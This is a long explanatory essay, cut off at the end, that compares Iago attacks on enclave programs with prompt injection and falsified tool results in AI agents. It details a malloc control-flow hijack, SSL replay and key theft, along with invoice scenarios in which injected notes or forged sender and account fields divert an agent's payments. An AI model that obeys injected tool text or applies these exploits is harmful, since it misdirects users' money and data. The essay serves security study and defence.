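# Iago attacks as a model for prompt injection and spoofed tool outputs in AI agents

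## What do an AI agent and an ordinary program have to trust?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which can let it read mail, search the web, edit files and run commands. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model uses to produce its next step. Anyone who can write or alter those results therefore has some chance of steering the agent without changing the model or the user's request.

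Checkoway and Shacham's *Iago Attacks* (2013) described a similar arrangement in operating systems. It showed how a malicious operating system could subvert a program whose memory it could neither read nor change, using only the values it returned when the program requested a service. Engineers who build protected programs have worked on defences ever since, and some of those defences might be useful for agents, depending on how alike the two situations are.

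### A program and its operating system

An ordinary program can compute on the memory it already has, but it needs a system call to open a file, send data over a network or get more memory. A system call is a request to the operating system. The kernel, the part of the operating system that handles these requests, sends back a return value.

A Linux program that needs another 4,096 bytes of memory can call `mmap` with that length and no address. According to the Linux manual's *mmap(2)* page, the kernel then picks an address that doesn't conflict with the program's existing mappings, sets up the new region there and returns the address. If the call fails, the program gets −1 and an error code. Otherwise, it starts writing data at the returned address, normally without checking that the region is really new. The manual does recommend comparing the returned address with the requested one in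 a special case, but that check is meant to deal with an old kernel that doesn't recognise a newer option, not a hostile one.

Skipping the check is reasonable because the kernel has more privilege than the program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layout of a secure system as a trusted computing base, which must work correctly even under attack, and a boundary where that base approves or rejects requests from everything else. In an operating system, the kernel belongs to the trusted base, applications are outside it, and the system-call interface is the boundary.

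In this layout, the kernel checks what a program requests, because the program might try to access another user's files, but the program doesn't check what the kernel returns. Checking would gain it little, because a malicious kernel doesn't need carefully chosen return values to attack it. As Checkoway and Shacham point out, the kernel runs at higher privilege on the processor and manages the program's memory, so it could simply read the program's secrets or rewrite its code.

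### What an enclave changes

Sometimes the owner of a program doesn't want to trust the machine it runs on. A hospital might rent servers from a cloud provider to process patient records, but want to keep those records hidden from the provider and from any intruder who has broken into the provider's operating system.

An enclave is a region of memory and code that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In Intel's SGX, which the Linux kernel documentation describes on its *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* page, only threads running inside the enclave can access its memory. The processor lets execution enter the enclave only at a fixed set of points and encrypts the enclave's contents before they leave the processor's cache.

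The meaning of "enclave" has broadened since SGX. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes SGX, which protects part of a single application, from newer hardware such as AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, including its kernel. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI systems, uses "enclave" for the newer kind too. A protected virtual machine can handle many system calls with its own kernel, so it needs the outside mostly for devices like the disk and the network.

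Neither kind is self-sufficient. An SGX-style enclave cannot reach the network or the file system on its own, as *HPCCFA* (2026) explains, and needs an interface to the untrusted software around it. *KingsGuard* (2026), which proposes an enclave design of its own, spells out what happens when enclave code needs a service from the operating system:

1. The enclave code makes a special call and supplies the data that has to go outside.
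2. A small trusted monitor checks the size of that data, copies it out of protected memory and hands control to the untrusted application that hosts the enclave.
3. Once the outside software has done the work, the monitor copies the result back into the enclave, after a bounds check.

The bounds check in the last step confirms only that the result fits in the available space, so a wrong result that fits will pass.

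Designers shrink this interface to different degrees. Liu and colleagues contrast two systems that run unmodified Linux programs inside SGX. Occlum processes most system calls in a library within the enclave before forwarding operations to the host kernel, while Mystikos invokes Linux's system calls more directly. Both still depend on the host kernel. Checkoway and Shacham leave denial of service out of their analysis because no enclave can force the host to respond, and a malicious kernel could always crash or decline to start.

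They describe the new relationship as one between peers. The kernel can normally read or write an application's memory at will, but once the application is protected, the two only exchange messages. The application's programmers wrote it for the old relationship, in which checking the kernel's answers was pointless, so it still uses them without checking. Return values, once a minor concern, have therefore become the kernel's main way to attack the application.

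### The agent loop

Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents as AI models that act on computer systems for a user by "calling tools in a loop". At each step, the model only receives a context, which is all the text it is given (plus images or sound, for some models), and produces more text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It runs the tool calls and writes the results into the model's context.

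*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness takes the user's request and adds it to a prompt that already contains general instructions, a list of tools, the rules for running commands, and the current folder.
2. The model receives this prompt and produces some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a shell command that prints the README file.
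3. The harness runs the command. Until this point nothing has happened on the user's machine.
4. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt, with an identifier that ties it to the call, and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model produces another tool call, in which case the harness goes back to step 3, or a message to the user, which ends the turn.

A single turn might include hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole history with each request because its developers wanted requests to be self-contained. So a false result that enters at step 4 is still in the history at later steps. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version, but there's no reason to expect this to remove the false result.

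The model never has the README file itself, only text that the harness has put where the command's output belongs. It can make a second tool call to check the first, which is often sensible, but the same harness also puts that result into the prompt as text.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides that prompt into instructions, which come from the developer and the user, and data, which the agent collects as it works. The data can also come from more than one source. When an agent fetches an email, for example, the mail service generates the message's identifier and sender field, while the subject and body come from whoever wrote the email. The identifier and sender field are metadata, the parts of a tool result that the tool itself produces. The harness passes all of this to the model in one block of text, with field names,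 quotation marks and brackets to show which piece is which.

Conventional software reads those marks with a parser, which follows fixed rules about where a field begins and ends. A language model infers the structure from the text and usually gets it right. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that the model has no category for "data" or for "instructions" and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text.

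Developers do try to add the categories back. In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it, and tool output has its own type. These labels surely help, but a model learns to follow them through training, which Christodorescu and colleagues argue makes them a poor foundation for security. When a processor marks a region of memory as non-executable, code there never runs, whereas a model trained to treat certain text as non-executable does so with some probability, which varies with the input. If the model is right 99% of the time, an attacker will look for inputs that fall in the other 1%. The model is still a large part of what an agent's user has to trust.

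Indirect prompt injection exploits this. It reaches the model through content the model reads while working, and leaves the user's request unchanged. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. In that case the model mistakes data for a command. Choi and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include cases where the model mistakes an outsider's text for trustworthy data, such as a sender's name. The broader usage suits a comparison with enclaves better, because a system call's return value is also data and was never meant as a command.

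### Tools from other people

Codex's shell command runs on the user's own machine, but many of an agent's tools belong to someone else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications built on language models to outside tools and data. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the application calls them. MCP is very widely used. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

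The *Tools* (2026) chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification uses a weather service as its running example. The client calls a tool named `get_weather` with the location "New York". The server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and a flag indicating that no error occurred, and the client passes this on to the model. The example message doesn't show where the server got the temperature. A tool can also declare a format for its results, such as a number for the temperature and another for the humidity, and the specification recommends that clients check results against it. This check would catch a missing number but not a false one.

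Some results do more than inform. For a server that manages shopping baskets, the specification suggests returning an identifier when the agent creates a basket, which the model must then supply whenever it adds an item. The protocol treats the identifier as an ordinary string, and the model is responsible for carrying it forward. This is quite close to `mmap`. In both cases a value comes back from outside, and the recipient uses it to determine where its next action takes effect. (The server should still check that the caller has a right to the basket, as the specification notes, but that protects the basket's owner. It does nothing for an agent whose server is dishonest.)

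### Where a false result can arise

The host could falsify any answer an enclave receives. Liu and colleagues note that the usual threat model for protected virtual machines gives the adversary control of all external inputs. An agent's results pass through more systems, run by different people, and could be falsified in at least five places.

- The author of the content. Anyone who can send an email, post a product review or comment on a software project can get text into a tool result while the tool, the server and the network all work properly. This is the attacker Choi and colleagues assume. Such an author writes only the fields that the service leaves open to outsiders, so the body of an email but not its sender field.
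- The tool or its server. A malicious server can return anything it likes, metadata and error messages included. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitise their output, which is no help when the server is the attacker. In Codex, Bolin adds, the built-in sandbox applies only to the agent's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.
- The link between the harness and the tool. Companies put load balancers, proxies and gateways here for perfectly good reasons, and the July 2026 version of MCP places the names of methods and tools in message headers so that gateways can route requests more easily. Reading a header is harmless enough. A gateway that decrypts the traffic, though, could also rewrite the result.
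- The router to the model. Most harnesses send the context to a model on someone else's servers, and in Codex the address of those servers is a setting the user can change. A router is a service that sits between the harness and the model provider, forwards requests and responses, and sees both in plain text. It can alter a tool result that reached the harness intact. It can also alter what comes back, so that the harness runs a command the model never produced.
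- The host machine. Whoever controls the computer under the harness controls the files, the output of every command and the harness itself. This looks like the enclave's situation, but without an enclave it's actually worse: the harness is an ordinary program, and its operating system can rewrite it outright.

Gateways and routers are intermediaries that can read and change messages between the agent, its tools and its model. Their position resembles that of the malicious kernel, which handles every request and writes every answer. Someone who posts a web comment controls far less, perhaps a few sentences inside one otherwise genuine result, but those sentences go to a language model, which has no fixed rule for telling them apart from the rest of the result.

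So a false tool result may not work on an agent the way a false return value works on a protected program, and whether it does may depend on which of the five attackers is involved. It is also unclear which enclave defences would still work when a language model receives the false result.

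## How can a malicious operating system control a program through return values alone?

Engineers had built working systems to protect a program from its operating system before anyone knew how much harm a false return value could do. Checkoway and Shacham had one of these systems, Overshadow, particularly in mind when they wrote their paper.

### Overshadow and the warnings of 2008

*Overshadow* (Chen, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2008) describes a system for running unmodified Linux programs on an ordinary Linux kernel that an attacker might have taken over completely. The protection sits in the virtual machine monitor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, and uses a technique called cloaking. The program reads its own memory as normal, but the kernel gets only an encrypted view of it. Before the kernel can access a page of that memory, the monitor encrypts the page and stores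 a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. The monitor checks the hash before the program uses the page again, and stops the program if the contents have changed. The kernel can still move pages to disk when memory runs short, but it can't read them or alter them unnoticed.

That left the system calls. Overshadow adds a small piece of trusted code, a shim, to each program, and the shim handles some calls with great care. It turns reads and writes of protected files into operations on encrypted memory, for example. But most calls go to the kernel with no special handling, including `getpid`, which returns the number that identifies the running process. Chen and colleagues listed it among the calls with no interesting side effects. They also conceded that the effects of maliciously changing "seemingly innocuous parts" of the interface were still largely unstudied. (The design has aged well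 all the same: Chen and colleagues won a Most Influential Paper Award for it in 2026.)

Ports and Garfinkel (2008) warned in *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems* that a malicious operating system could use false return values to trick a program into revealing its secrets. One of their examples was a lock, which a program uses so that only one of its threads changes some data at a time. The operating system could grant the lock to two threads at once. Since it also decides when each thread runs, it could time them so that their changes conflict, and correctly written code would then corrupt its own data.

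In another example, a web server tries to open `index.html`. The kernel could instead open the server's private key file and swap in the matching file of hashes so that the check succeeds. The server would then send out its key as if it were the home page. *BesFS* (2018), a later file system for enclaves, dealt with the same weakness and showed that encrypting and authenticating file contents is not enough when the operating system can return inconsistent results.

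In both of Ports and Garfinkel's examples, the kernel fails to provide the service the program requested. In one, the lock isn't exclusive, and in the other, the file isn't the one the program named. So they looked for ways to guarantee the services, such as a trusted clock, a trusted source of random numbers, and a second process ID outside the kernel's control. Checkoway and Shacham found that a return value can also do harm unrelated to the service requested.

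### The name and the threat model

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago ruins Othello by talking to him. Checkoway and Shacham chose the name because their malicious kernel gets a program to act against its own interests just by communicating with it, and they thank Katharine Tillman for suggesting it. The name was in print by July 2012, in a technical report that preceded their March 2013 conference paper. In *Emilia* (2021), Cui, Zhao and Lie credit the 2008 work with identifying the attack and the 2013 paper with naming it. Their testing tool, named after Iago's wife, who exposes him, found 51 Iago vulnerabilities in 17 applications.

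Checkoway and Shacham assume an unmodified program with unmodified libraries, shielded by a protection system they leave abstract. The malicious kernel can return any value in response to a system call. An attack succeeds if it makes the program disclose its secrets or otherwise misbehave, at the extreme by carrying out any computation the attacker chooses, but not if it merely stops the program.

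They also consider only scalar return values, which are single numbers. When a program calls `read` on a file, the kernel fills a buffer with data and returns a count of the bytes, and only the count is a scalar. This restriction makes the result more surprising. Programmers have long known that file contents can be hostile, and careful ones write code to handle that, but very few write code to handle a hostile process ID.

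To test the attacks, Checkoway and Shacham modified a Debian version of the Linux 2.6.32 kernel. They added or deleted only 141 lines in the kernel itself and wrote a loadable module with a core of 354 lines, plus 111 lines for each of the two attacks they ran. The module replaced just three system calls, all related to memory.

### A repeated process ID

The mildest attack makes an Apache web server accept the same encrypted session twice. It exploits SSL, the protocol that encrypted web connections before TLS replaced it. At the start of an SSL connection, the client and the server each contribute a fresh random number, and the client adds a secret. Both sides derive their encryption keys from these three values.

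In the most common configuration at the time, the server's random number was its only protection against replay, in which an attacker records a client's encrypted messages and sends them again later. The server would accept the old messages only if it picked the same number again.

Apache's encryption module collects randomness from the kernel once, in a parent process, and keeps it in a pool. The parent then creates child processes to handle connections, and every child inherits an identical copy of the pool. To avoid generating identical numbers, each child stirs in its process ID and the time in seconds. Neither is secret, but the combination ought to be different for every child. The kernel supplies both, so it can proceed as follows:

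1. It records the packets that a client sends to one child process.
2. It fakes a network connection to another child and replays the packets.
3. When the second child calls `getpid` and `time`, the kernel returns the values that it returned to the first.
4. The second child generates the same random number as the first and accepts the recorded session as a new one.

If the session contained an instruction to transfer money, the server might repeat the transfer, unless the payment software has its own defence against repeats. A child's pool changes after its first connection, but the kernel can crash the child, and the parent will then create a replacement with the original pool. The kernel has no time limit for doing all this unless the protection system supplies a trustworthy clock, in which case it would have to finish within the same second.

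Checkoway and Shacham didn't run this attack themselves. They relied on experiments in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), in which Ristenpart and Yilek repeatedly restarted a virtual machine from a saved snapshot and checked whether its Apache server reused randomness. On VirtualBox, it did in every pair of restarts they compared. On VMware, it did in between none and six in ten of the pairs, depending mostly on timing and whether the machine's clock could catch up. Ristenpart and Yilek could extract the server's secret signing key from signatures that shared the same randomness. They also saw the server's SSL random number repeat and wrote that they didn't know how to exploit it, but Checkoway and Shacham's replay is one way to do so.

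The two situations differ slightly. Ristenpart and Yilek found that a child process also mixes in part of its runtime stack, which Checkoway and Shacham don't mention. Restarting from a snapshot tends to restore those stack contents. Two children of the same parent would probably have the same contents too, but neither paper reports testing this.

Ports and Garfinkel's proposals wouldn't have prevented the replay. Their trusted source of random numbers wouldn't help a child process that never requests any, and the child may be unable to request them because child processes often run with restricted privileges. Their second process ID would ensure that signals reach the right process, but Apache would still rely on the ordinary ID never repeating. The ordinary ID can repeat even on an honest machine, so if a child crashes and its replacement gets the old number, it's hard to say that the kernel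 has broken any rule.

### An address on the stack

The other attacks target memory, and all of them depend on the stack, the region where a program keeps track of the functions it is running. When one function calls another, the processor saves the address of the instruction to return to on the stack. The program resumes at this address, called the saved instruction pointer, when the called function finishes, so an attacker who can overwrite it can make the program run different code.

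An attacker who can overwrite more of the stack can do more, using return-oriented programming. The attacker writes a series of addresses to the stack, each pointing to a fragment of code already in the program. The fragments run one after another, and together they do what the attacker wants. The protection system keeps the kernel from changing the program's code, but that doesn't stop this attack, because it adds no code.

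In the simplest case, a program calls `mmap` to get 1,024 bytes of new memory and then calls `read` to fill them with data. The malicious kernel responds to `mmap` with an address on the program's stack. The program passes that address to `read`, and up to 1,024 bytes of incoming data overwrite the saved instruction pointers. The kernel couldn't have written there directly, but a protection system that copies input wherever the program requests it will put the data there.

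*InkTag* (Hofmann, Kim and colleagues, 2013), a protection system presented at the same conference, traces this to the assumption that the stack and newly mapped memory occupy separate regions. InkTag makes the program check each new region against its own list of existing ones. *TrustShadow* (2017) applies a similar check on phones and other devices with ARM processors, and kills the program if it finds an overlap.

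Few programmers call `mmap` and `read` directly, but the standard C functions for reading files do. `fread`, `fgets`, `scanf` and eleven others allocate a buffer, typically of 4,096 bytes, through `mmap` and fill it through `read`. A program that reads a file with any of these functions is therefore open to the attack.

The attack needs slightly more than return values. The false return value determines where the data is written, but the data itself still has to reach the program. In their experiments, Checkoway and Shacham supplied it as ordinary input, redirected from a file or sent over a network connection, so the kernel didn't have to falsify anything about it.

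### One call to malloc

Checkoway and Shacham's main result is that a malicious kernel can make a four-line program run code of the attacker's choice by altering a few return values. The program reads no input. It calls `malloc`, the C library's function for allocating memory, to request 100 bytes, and then exits.

The attack depends on how `malloc` keeps track of the heap, a large block of memory that it gets from the kernel and hands out in pieces. Whenever `malloc` hands out a piece, it writes the size of the remaining part at the beginning of that part. The kernel's return values give `malloc` the addresses where the heap begins and ends. So the kernel can choose the beginning to control where `malloc` writes the size, and the end to control what that size is.

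More exactly, let S be the start of the heap, E its end, and nb the size of the piece that `malloc` hands out, including 4 bytes for bookkeeping. The remainder starts at S + nb, and its size field is 4 bytes further on. Its size is E − S − nb. `malloc` also sets the lowest bit of that number to 1, as a flag which indicates that the preceding piece is in use. In this attack that amounts to adding 1, so `malloc` writes:

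- the value E − S − nb + 1
- at the address S + nb + 4

This is harmless when the operating system behaves correctly, because the memory between S and E is free. But the arithmetic works the same way if that memory is in use, or even if E is lower than S. Addresses on the 32-bit machine in the experiment wrap around to zero at 2³², so a heap that ends below its start appears to be very large.

The numbers in the paper's example work out like this.

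The program requests 100 bytes, and `malloc` adds 4 for bookkeeping. The total is already a multiple of 8, as `malloc` requires, so the size `nb` is 104.

The attacker wants to overwrite the saved instruction pointer that `malloc`'s internal function will use when it returns. This pointer is stored at 0xbfffe03c (0x marks a base-16 number). Setting S + 104 + 4 equal to that address gives S = 0xbfffdfd0.

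The attacker wants the program to continue in `gets`, a library function that reads a line of input. Its code begins at 0xb7ef2010. Setting E − S − 104 equal to that address gives E = 0x177ef0048. This is too long for 32 bits, so the leading 1 is dropped, leaving E = 0x77ef0048.

Two details could block the attack, but by luck neither does. `malloc` can write the number only at addresses that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, and the compiler happens to place saved instruction pointers at such addresses on the stack. The flag makes the number 0xb7ef2011, which is one byte past the start of `gets`, so the program skips the first instruction. That instruction is exactly one byte long and only saves a value the program would need when returning from `gets`, and in this attack `gets` never returns.

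The kernel still has to get S and E into `malloc`'s records. `malloc` normally enlarges the heap with the system call `brk`, which sets the end of the program's data memory. The program passes the end it wants and the kernel returns the end it gets. Passing 0 just returns the current end. Five altered returns are enough:

| System call | Argument | Value returned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `brk` | 0 | 0xbfffdfcf | Puts the current end of data memory one byte below S |
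| `brk` | 0xc001efcf | 0xc001efcf | Grants the space `malloc` requested, or appears to |
| `brk` | 0xc001f000 | 0x77ef0048 | Appears to be a failure, but leaves E on record |
| `mmap2` | 0x1000 | 0xbfffe000 | Places the input buffer for `gets` on the stack |
| `read` | 0x1000 | 0x1e | Reports 30 bytes of input |

The kernel deliberately sets the first value one byte below S, a multiple of 8. `malloc` needs the heap to start at a multiple of 8, so it moves the start up to S and calls `brk` again to make up for the adjustment. The kernel can then return E from that extra call.

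E is lower than the address `malloc` requested, so the C library treats the call as a failure, but it has already stored E as the current end of data memory. `malloc` then looks up the current end, and the library returns the stored E without calling the kernel again. In `malloc`'s records, the heap now starts near the top of the stack and is about 3.1 billion bytes long, which is more than enough for a 104-byte piece. `malloc` allocates the piece and writes the size of the remainder to memory, which overwrites its own saved instruction pointer with an address inside `gets`.

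The rest of the attack repeats the one on `mmap` and `read`. When `gets` needs a buffer, the kernel returns a stack address from `mmap2`, the 32-bit version of `mmap`, and the input overwrites another saved instruction pointer. In the demonstration, 30 bytes of input made the program print "Hi there!" and exit. Under an honest kernel, it exits without printing anything. A longer input could have made it carry out any computation.

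Much of this sequence is ordinary. The second `brk` call returns exactly what the program requested. `malloc` itself writes the fatal word, and it works as designed throughout, including when it recovers from an apparent failure.

The kernel needs to know where everything is in memory. Linux normally makes this hard by placing a program's stack and libraries at random addresses, but Checkoway and Shacham launched their victim programs through a helper program that turned off this randomization. They argue that randomization doesn't matter much, because the kernel creates the process and so decides where things go. That seems right for an unmodified program. A protection system could shuffle the layout itself at startup. They call this idea intriguing, but point to earlier attacks that worked despite uncertainty about memory layout.

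### Stealing a server's private key

The `malloc` attack works only on a program's first call to `malloc`, because the library then fixes the heap's location. In principle that's enough, since the attacker can then run any code. But the program may not have loaded its secrets yet, and the attacker's code might have to reproduce much of the program's normal work to get them. It is often easier to let the program do that work and take over later.

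Checkoway and Shacham did this to `s_server`, a small server that comes with the OpenSSL encryption library. It loads a private key from a file, accepts an encrypted connection, and prints whatever it receives. They assume that the protection system hides both the key file and the server's memory from the kernel. The attack makes the server run out of memory at a moment of the kernel's choosing:

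1. While the server starts up, the kernel alters the first three `brk` returns so that `malloc` initially has 77,824 bytes left to hand out.
2. The attacker connects to the server with OpenSSL's own client program and sends the attack data over the encrypted connection.
3. The server calls `malloc` for a 16,384-byte buffer to hold the decrypted data. `malloc` no longer has that much, so it requests more through `brk`, and the kernel refuses by returning the old value.
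4. `malloc` falls back on `mmap`, and the kernel returns an address on the stack.
5. The server decrypts the attack data into this supposed buffer and overwrites a saved instruction pointer. When the function that reads the data finishes, the attacker's chain of code fragments prints the secret part of the RSA key and exits.

The attack succeeds without breaking the encryption, because the protocol accepts the attacker as a legitimate client and the server decrypts the attack data itself. The refusal in step 3 isn't suspicious, since an honest kernel that had run out of memory would return the same result.

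This method is less general than the first. The kernel can't always force a refusal at the right allocation. If a program allocates a lot of memory early and then frees it, `malloc` may meet later requests from the freed memory without calling the kernel. A harmless assertion in the library also restricts where the false end of the heap can be.

### Why the interface is hard to secure

Checkoway and Shacham give three reasons. One is that nobody designed system calls for communication with an untrusted party. In their paper's subtitle, they call the interface a bad "untrusted RPC interface". A remote procedure call (RPC) is a way for one program to request work from another, often on a different machine. Programmers who used system calls had no reason to expect the false or malformed replies that network programmers usually expect.

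System calls occur at every layer of a program, so someone who wants to secure an application has to understand the calls that its libraries make as well as its own. Avoiding `malloc` in the application's own code isn't enough, for example, because the library function `printf`, which prints text, also calls it.

For the comparison with agents, the most important reason is that programs use return values for purposes other than their stated meaning. A process ID is meant to identify a process, but Apache also uses it to keep random numbers from repeating. A defender who tries to guarantee each system call's specified behavior may miss these other uses. Ports and Garfinkel recognized part of this problem in 2008, when they noted that a kernel might follow the specification and still violate an application's assumptions. Finding all such assumptions would require examining the programs, because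 the specification doesn't list them.

The memory attacks fit this description less neatly. `mmap` is supposed to return the address of a new region, and the address the kernel returns is plainly false. The consequence still goes beyond the value's stated meaning, because the false address ends up determining which code runs next.

### What the paper leaves open

Checkoway and Shacham say "emphatically" that they don't claim to have broken Overshadow. They ran their attacks on ordinary Linux without any protection system and treated the protection as an assumption. This made their results relevant to many designs, but they couldn't be certain that an attack would work on any particular one. Overshadow's shim intercepts `mmap` and keeps a complete list of the program's memory regions, which is the information needed to spot an overlap, but it passes `getpid` through. So the Apache attack may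 be more likely to work on Overshadow as built than the more spectacular `malloc` attack.

According to Cui and colleagues, almost all isolation systems built after the 2013 paper handle memory management themselves. That deals with the known memory attacks, but Checkoway and Shacham doubted that checking for overlapping regions would be enough. Programs sometimes map memory over an existing region for legitimate reasons, so an overlap doesn't prove an attack. Checkoway and Shacham also expected variants in which the kernel returns no overlapping region. In 2012 the security researcher Jon Oberheide had shown that a program's stack can grow into other memory even under an honest kernel. A malicious kernel would make this easier because it decides how far apart the two are.

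Ports and Garfinkel had argued that checking a return value is often easier than computing it. Checkoway and Shacham suspect that the difference in difficulty is smaller than people had thought, at least for complicated tasks such as managing memory. They end by asking whether a program can always verify a return value as soon as it arrives, from the current state of the system, or whether it can accept some values only provisionally and confirm them once later values turn out to be consistent.

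If the kernel returns 12:00 as the time, a program with no other clock cannot disprove it. If the next call returns 11:59, at least one of the two readings was wrong, but the program may already have acted on the first. Catching such contradictions requires storing earlier returns, so Checkoway and Shacham also asked whether a verifier can manage with a fixed amount of stored information however long the program runs, or whether it needs more and more. They had no answer, and suggested writing software specifically for untrusted kernels, perhaps with a different interface.

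## Is a false tool result the same kind of attack?

Agents are new software, so their developers could have planned for false answers from the start, as Checkoway and Shacham suggested for programs on untrusted kernels. They mostly haven't. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), applications that use the Model Context Protocol commonly put a tool's output into the model's context without filtering or validating it. Linux programs similarly write to whatever address `mmap` returns without checking it.

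*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives the closest existing comparison of the two situations, a formal one. It applies one definition of integrity both to agents under prompt injection and to programs that run partly inside an enclave, and cites Iago attacks as the danger in the enclave case. The definition compares a system with a reference version of itself. For an agent, the reference follows the same plan with a model that reads untrusted content but never obeys it. For an enclave program, the reference keeps every function inside the enclave. The system has "relative integrity" if, given the same trusted inputs, an attacker can make it do only what an attacker could also make the reference do.

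Dongol doesn't go on to match the kernel with a tool server, or a return value with a tool result. That part of the comparison requires combining the two literatures.

### The parts side by side

| Iago attack | AI agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Protected program | Harness and model together | The harness makes the call, but the model interprets the result |
| Malicious kernel | Malicious tool server, gateway or router | The kernel answers every call, while a tool server answers only its own |
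| Return value, often a number | Tool result, usually text | Text can contain instructions as well as values |
| Hijacked control flow | Changed next action | An agent's next action should depend on the result |

The kernel's control over every call matters because Iago attacks can take several steps. The attack on `malloc` needed five altered return values in the right order. A malicious weather server receives only the requests for weather, so it would have to succeed within an answer or two. A router could manage a longer sequence because it receives the agent's whole context with each request. It could also give the model a false result while the harness still has the true one. This mismatch can't arise in an ordinary program, where the same code calls `mmap` and uses the address.

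In both settings, a false value can go unused for a while before it causes harm. The false heap boundaries in the attack on the OpenSSL server had no effect until the attacker connected. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that saves the details of an Acme invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user mentions "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the invoice was false, the harm comes a day after the agent read it.

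The last row of the table is the weakest match. In the `malloc` attack, a number that should describe a block of memory overwrites the address of the next instruction. No correct program allows this, so it always means something has gone wrong. But an agent summarising a software issue may find that the issue depends on another and reasonably read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a program that loads new code while it runs, and point out that agents sometimes need to do this. A tool's documentation, for example, has to affect what the agent does. So a change of plan after a tool result is not in itself a sign of an attack.

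Another objection, which has some merit, is that a malicious tool server is just an ordinary hostile server and has nothing to do with kernels. Checkoway and Shacham themselves write that a protected program talking to a remote service faces "the traditional network security problem". System calls connected a program to a kernel it trusted, whereas the Model Context Protocol has always connected software from different parties. But conventional network programs usually accept only a few expected kinds of reply. An agent might act on anything in the reply, which leaves it about as exposed as a program that never expected a hostile kernel.

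### Values that only the supplier controls

Checkoway and Shacham considered only single numbers falsified by the kernel. Cui and colleagues also let the kernel falsify whole buffers of data, but they count a value as part of an Iago attack only if nobody outside the operating system could have set it. The output of `getsockopt`, which a program uses to look up the settings of a network connection, can qualify. File contents don't, because anyone with access to the file could have written them. This distinction seems sensible, because a program that hostile file contents can break is vulnerable even when the operating system isn't malicious.

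Other researchers use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues extend it to attacks by a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and test false values from virtual devices as well as from the kernel. *Ringmaster* (2026), a paper on enclaves on ARM processors, includes false data from the file system and the network.

Under the strict version, if an outsider could have written the value while every tool, server and intermediary worked properly, the attack on the agent isn't an Iago attack, however much damage it does.

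### One invoice, three falsifications

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Acme's latest invoice. The agent finds an email with an invoice for 1,200 euros and pays it. The tool result it relied on includes the sender, the amount, the account number and a notes field. An attacker could falsify this result in at least three ways.

The attacker could put an instruction in the notes field, such as one to make another payment to a different account. To do this, the attacker only needs to be able to send the user an invoice. Since outsiders are free to write in that field, the strict definition excludes this attack, which is an ordinary instruction injection.

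The attacker could instead send their own invoice and make the tool result show Acme as the sender. The sender field is metadata, which Choi and colleagues class as trusted. If a malicious tool server or gateway changes that field, the attack is an Iago attack even in the strict sense, because the email's author couldn't have set the value.

But that depends on the mail service. Senders can write any address in an email's "From" line, so the receiving service has to check it. If it doesn't, outsiders control the field and it's no longer an Iago value. An outsider might also write text in the body of an email that the model mistakes for a separate email from Acme, which is a case of agent data injection. The real sender field is still correct and the tool has returned nothing false, but the model may respond as if it had.

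Finally, the attacker could take a genuine invoice from Acme and change only the account number. To do this, the attacker must control the mail tool, or a gateway or router that can alter its results. The attack needs no instruction. As Girrens and Wang point out, the agent can carry out exactly the steps the user intended and still send the money to the attacker's account.

Read literally, the strict definition excludes this attack too, because an invoice's author can write any account number. That is an odd result when the invoice really comes from Acme, because Acme has no reason to redirect its own money and no other outsider can edit its invoice. If Acme is honest and nobody has broken into its systems, only someone who handles the tool result could have paired the wrong account number with the right sender. The combination therefore meets the definition, even though the account number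 alone does not. *Ringmaster*'s broader usage would include the attack without this extra step.

Dongol reaches a different verdict on similar invoices. In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the reference agent makes one payment to the payee named on it. The real agent obeys whatever the invoice tells it to do:

- If the invoice says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the agent fails the test, because no invoice can make the reference pay twice.
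- If it says to delete Bob's email afterwards, the agent also fails, because the reference never deletes anything for this task.
- If it says to change the payee to Mallory, the agent passes. The attacker could have got the same payment from the reference by writing Mallory's name in the payee field.

A changed account number would pass for the same reason. Dongol still considers such attacks harmful but attributes them to a weakness in the plan, which should perhaps allow payments only to known payees. Relative integrity measures what an attacker gains from the model's obedience, so an agent could have it and still pay a false invoice.

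The Iago pattern involves how the program uses a value, as well as who carries out the attack. The program relies on the value for something beyond its stated meaning, as when Apache used a process ID to keep its random numbers from repeating. The instruction in the notes field fits this part of the pattern well, because text that should only describe an invoice directs the agent. The changed account number doesn't fit, because the agent uses it as an account number. The number is simply wrong, like the private key that Ports and Garfinkel's malicious kernel returns in place of a home page.

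A sender field forged by a malicious tool is the closest of the three attacks to the original Iago attack because it shares both of its features. The field is supposed to show who sent a message, but the agent uses it as a reason to release money, and only the supplier of the result can falsify it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An Iago attack needs a specific bug. According to Cui and colleagues, the program must fail to check a return value and then use it unsafely. A programmer can find where this happens in the code and fix it. The specificity also helps the attacker. For example, Checkoway and Shacham could calculate exactly which two addresses would make `malloc` overwrite its own return address.

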